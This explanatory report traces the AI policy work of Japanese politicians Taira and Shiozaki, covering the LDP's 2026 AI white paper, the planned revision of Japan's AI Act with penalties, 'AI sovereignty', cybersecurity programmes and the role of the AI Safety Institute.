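Taira's subcommittee reopened the question in the white paper of 19 May 2026. It asked the Cabinet Office to examine measures "including penalties" against companies that refuse Article 16 requests in bad faith. It gave the same reason the five had given in 2024, that Japan must not be worse informed in an emergency than the United States, Europe and China. The subcommittee also asked the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important to society should report on their safety arrangements.

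These two requests would restore the draft's reporting duty and part of its penalties, but not the seven duties or the designation of developers. In both cases the party asked for a study rather than a law, although it criticised the habit of legislating only after a serious accident. In the chapter on creators, it wanted officials to use their existing powers immediately by seeking explanations from services that often produce copies of protected works.

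The government has acted on this. In July the cabinet adopted a new AI Basic Plan that commits to using Article 16 more flexibly and reviewing the Act continuously. A Cabinet Office working group on the legal system first met on 28 October. At its second meeting, on 11 November, officials proposed a safety duty for companies with sufficiently capable AI, reports to the state, official recommendations, and orders backed by penalties, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案*, 2026).

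According to 日本時事新聞, the working group's outline of 18 November resembles the 2024 draft in several ways. It covers AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and AI whose unexpected behaviour could cause serious disruption. A company would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. Penalties would be "indirect", in that the state would punish a company for refusing to report or comply, not for weak safety measures as such. The 2024 draft's enforcement slide set out much the same design. The outline also gives AISI a larger role.

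Under the outline, the law would cover foreign services once they reached a certain level of use in Japan, a question the volunteers had left open. The outline still sets no threshold for a model's capability. Officials gave the working group two foreign examples, the EU's 10²⁵ calculations in training and the 10²⁶ in American state laws such as California's, but did not choose a number for Japan. The outline includes a general duty to take safety measures, whereas the draft listed seven specific measures.

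Companies disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including a risk report every six months. Google warned against rigid rules and against duties that apply before a product's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the law to apply equally to foreign services so that the burden would not fall only on Japanese companies.

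According to the outline, the government had already made inquiries under Article 16, and some companies, which it does not name, had refused to cooperate. The group did not have this evidence in 2024. The refusals confirm its basic point that Japan could not rely on voluntary answers, even without an emergency.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill, according to Jiji's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Companies offering advanced AI would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks. Kyodo reported that the bill would also require safety measures and reports of serious incidents, and introduce new penalties. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) put the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about $628,000, and reported that the bill would also allow on-site inspections and prison terms of up to a year. The fine would be small for a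 company of OpenAI's size. The government still has to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet.

The party made its request in May, before all of this, but the government had strong reasons of its own, including the growth of AI-assisted cyberattacks and the refusals under Article 16. The people who wrote the draft were again involved. Ikegai and Okada were on the government's expert panel on AI strategy in April, according to its minutes. A Jiji photograph from November 27 shows Shiozaki, by then state minister at the Cabinet Office, speaking at a meeting of the panel's working group.

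## What have the two said in public about AI, together and separately?

Taira and Shiozaki have mostly spoken about AI separately. Their remarks on whether Japan should build its own foundation models are broadly compatible. Taira has said more than Shiozaki about AI and cybersecurity. Neither has publicly given a clear personal view on when Japan should impose legally binding rules on AI companies. The party bodies they led have said much more on all three subjects, but party papers are weak evidence of what either man thinks because many people shape them.

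### Joint appearances and joint papers

A joint interview or press conference by the two is hard to find. The most likely joint occasion is the AI project team's meeting with Sam Altman on 10 April 2023. Both probably attended, since they held the team's two leading posts, but it is unclear what either said to him. Shiozaki gave two known conference talks that summer, both without Taira. Taira's later remarks come from a newspaper interview, a livestream with an AI engineer, and a talk to investors in April 2026.

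The two worked together again on the party's papers. In June 2026, News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy* identified Shiozaki as secretary-general of the AI and web3 Subcommittee, which Taira chaired, so they held the same posts as in 2023. The article credits Shiozaki with a "central role" in compiling the white paper of May 2026 but gives no details of what he wrote. It appeared within a month of the paper, so it is better evidence than the McCain Institute's much later biography is for 2023. The cover of the white paper's Japanese original, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), carries only the names of the headquarters and the subcommittee, and the annex lists only the outside advisers.

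Shiozaki's part in the December 2025 proposal on AISI is less certain. The same subcommittee issued it under Taira, but the text names no individuals, and it is unclear whether Shiozaki was already secretary-general.

Even less is clear about the 2025 white paper. In the 2026 paper, the LDP referred to three earlier editions, so a third must have followed those of 2023 and 2024, presumably in 2025. The party also said it had called in the previous edition for a new national strategy and one body to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Taira was a cabinet minister from October 2024 to October 2025, so someone else probably led the work. Shiozaki is a plausible candidate because he was running the party's Web3 Working Group at the time, but that is a guess.

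### Foundation models and "AI sovereignty"

Shiozaki's position on foundation models hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. In the summer of 2023, CNET Japan quoted his remark about the battleship Yamato in the headline of a report on plans for a "Japanese ChatGPT". The Yamato was enormously expensive and of little use against aircraft, so he presumably meant that Japan should not spend money on a prestige project that others had already overtaken. On 15 January 2026, according to Kwaak's paraphrase, he said that Japan was not looking to compete directly with American models such as GPT or Claude, and that Japanese models trained for specific uses would instead complement foreign general-purpose ones.

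Taira has put more weight on what Japan should build. In 2025 he told Gakusei Shinbun that Japan's gaps included a domestic language model strong in Japanese. According to the organiser's release on PR Times, he used his April 2026 talk to call for one trillion yen of public and private investment in AI and robotics, and for a foundation model for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines.

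These positions are compatible because a model for factory robots doesn't have to compete with ChatGPT. The 2023 white paper had also combined the use of foreign models with support for Japanese research.

The subcommittee developed this into a doctrine in 2026. It distinguished "sovereign AI", or owning a domestic general-purpose model, from "AI sovereignty", or keeping enough control and bargaining power over the whole chain of chips, computing, data, models and applications. It rejected what it called "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism" as neither realistic nor strategic. It said that in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, Japan should be able to replace a supplier or keep running without it, and that everywhere else it should use the world's best technology. A manufacturer could therefore rely on an American model for office work, but the government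 would want a substitute ready for any foreign model that helps run the power grid.

The subcommittee also wanted other countries to depend on Japan. Japanese companies hold 28% of the world market in chipmaking equipment, second to the United States, and 78% in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. The subcommittee proposed to protect these strengths and to turn the know-how of Japanese factories, hospitals and building sites into data for specialised models. Companies hold much of that data separately and worry about privacy law and trade secrets, so the industry ministry would set common standards and collect more data with test robots.

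The first of two difficulties with this plan is that general-purpose models might eventually replace specialised ones, as the subcommittee conceded in its paper. Its answer was to develop and deploy specialised models as fast as possible. If general-purpose models replace them anyway, the Japanese models Shiozaki described in January would lose their purpose, and Japan would still depend on foreign ones.

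The second is that a foreign company may not offer its best model to everyone. The subcommittee noted that in April 2026 Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because it could find many unknown software vulnerabilities. The subcommittee discussed this as a cybersecurity problem, but it is also a difficult problem for AI sovereignty. Japan's share of the photoresist market might help it negotiate access over time, but not soon enough for a bank that needed the model that week.

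One target in the paper also fits poorly with Shiozaki's remark, and the paper does not reconcile the two aims. The subcommittee wanted the industry ministry's robotics programme, which has a budget of 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026, to produce by 2027 a foundation for AI agents that matches the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That index compares the general ability of leading models, so Japan would be competing quite directly with the American companies.

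### How serious are the risks?

Taira's fullest remarks on risk are about cyberattacks. He told the April 2026 audience that "Project Glasswing Japan", modelled on an American programme, had started two days earlier. Japan's Financial Services Agency was leading it, with the central bank, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the country's three largest banks. Its aim was to strengthen the financial system's defences before attackers could use AI against it, and it drew on a report Anthropic had published on such threats. Taira expected the national cybersecurity centre to lead a wider version covering electricity, gas, communications and transport, with help from AISI and from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

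He led the party's cybersecurity headquarters. The programme for that event, T4I's *AI & Blockchain*, introduced him as the man who "leads Japan's national cybersecurity strategy", but the government runs that strategy. His account matches the white paper, which the subcommittee had compiled three days before he spoke. In it, the subcommittee asked the Financial Services Agency to organise AI-assisted searches for weaknesses, industry-wide exercises and early warnings. It also asked for checks on government and infrastructure systems to begin at once, without waiting for a new cybersecurity law to take effect.

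In an earlier livestream, when Taira was digital minister, he and the engineer Takahiro Anno discussed the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. The notes in *Takahiro Yasuno x Digital Minister Taira*, whose title misreads Anno's name, list the worries that the Chinese government could obtain users' data from servers in China and that cheap Chinese models could spread widely in Africa and other developing regions. The notes do not identify who said what, so they do not show which views were Taira's.

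There is less on record from Shiozaki about risk than from Taira. Shiozaki's interview with the newspaper Sankei in June 2026 was about the thinking behind the white paper, but News On Japan summarised the white paper's argument for AI sovereignty without quoting him. This doesn't show that he worries less than Taira, who had more occasion to talk about attacks because he had been minister for cybersecurity and then led the party's work on it.

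The subcommittee's most detailed response to the dangers of powerful models is its December 2025 proposal on AISI. The subcommittee heard from the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, on 26 November, and the Liberal Democratic Party published the text on 19 December. The proposal's main goal was for developers worldwide to commission AISI to evaluate their frontier models before release. The institute would work with other public agencies and private companies at first, and later do the technical work itself. It would also learn to test models for cybersecurity, in cooperation with its foreign counterparts.

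Besides the increase in staff to 60, the subcommittee wanted every ministry to send people to AISI, with several coming from those that deal with digital policy. The institute would be free to pay experts more than civil servants earn. The Cabinet Office and the industry ministry would share responsibility for it, and both would provide steady funding.

These evaluations would be voluntary, because a developer would have to ask for one. AISI cannot approve products or issue fines, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. Better pay and more staff could make its tests worth having, but a company in a hurry could still release a model without them.

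The 2026 white paper goes a little further on the most extreme risks. The subcommittee asked the communications ministry to lead international talks on when to audit especially powerful models that could threaten society, and how to contain them if they did. This recommendation, which concerns the Hiroshima AI Process, is the paper's only case for containment measures. The subcommittee did not define containment, which could mean anything from withdrawing a model from sale to shutting down the computers it runs on, and did not propose giving Japan the power to do either. It also wanted Japan to host an AI summit in fiscal 2028.

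### AI agents, jobs and the state

Taira and the subcommittee were also interested in AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions at each step. "AI can't have a bank account, so let's use stablecoins," Taira said in his April talk. Stablecoins are digital tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, and an agent could use them to pay for things on its own. Taira was speaking partly as deputy chair of the party's team on AI and on-chain finance, so he had a policy to promote.

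The subcommittee raised the same problem about the law in general, saying that Japanese procedures assume a human applies, decides and takes responsibility. It proposed a commission at the Digital Agency to review laws and guidelines across the ministries, and trials in which officials could test new rules and systems together. A new team under the AI minister would coordinate the work, and the Cabinet Office's AI policy staff would more than double.

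The subcommittee warned that companies reorganising around AI will cause unemployment, unstable wages and wider gaps between regions, and it wanted retraining and stronger safety nets ready in advance. It also asked the education ministry to train 3,000 teachers to use AI that summer, after an international comparison had ranked Japanese schools 54th out of 55 for their use of AI.

### When should rules be binding?

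Both men have said little in their own names about binding rules. Kwaak reported that Shiozaki expected regulations to frame the combination of foreign and Japanese models, but did not specify what kind. The headline of Taira's 2025 interview called for Japan to become the world's most "AI-friendly" country, a slogan the party also used for its strategy. The slogan suggests a preference for light rules, but is compatible with the strict rules the party had asked for in 2024 for a few dangerous models. The programme for Taira's April talk listed regulatory frameworks as a topic, but the organiser's highlights are mostly about investment, finance and cyber defence.

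The subcommittee was more specific. It argued that the choice between more and less regulation was out of date, and proposed to "design trust" by combining rules with technical controls, such as testing and auditing, and with better public understanding of AI. MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* treats the result as a call for more oversight, which is fair. Besides possible penalties for companies that refuse to give information, and possible safety reports from operators of especially important AI, the subcommittee raised the question of new rules on robots and voices:

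- **Robots.** An expert panel would consider whether owners or makers should register AI robots, who should pay after an accident, and what certification and insurance to require.
- **Voices.** The government would first publicise that imitating a performer's voice with AI can already be unlawful in some cases, and keep discussing whether performers need a stronger law.

In both areas the harm is to identifiable people, and existing law covers it only partly. The argument for binding rules on frontier models is different, because the state would have to act before any harm occurred. The subcommittee accepted that argument in principle when it asked lawmakers to keep updating binding law as the technology advances.

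Shiozaki addressed the government's working group on 27 November 2026, but *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* does not report what he said. As a state minister, the rank below a cabinet minister, he would have been presenting the government's policy.
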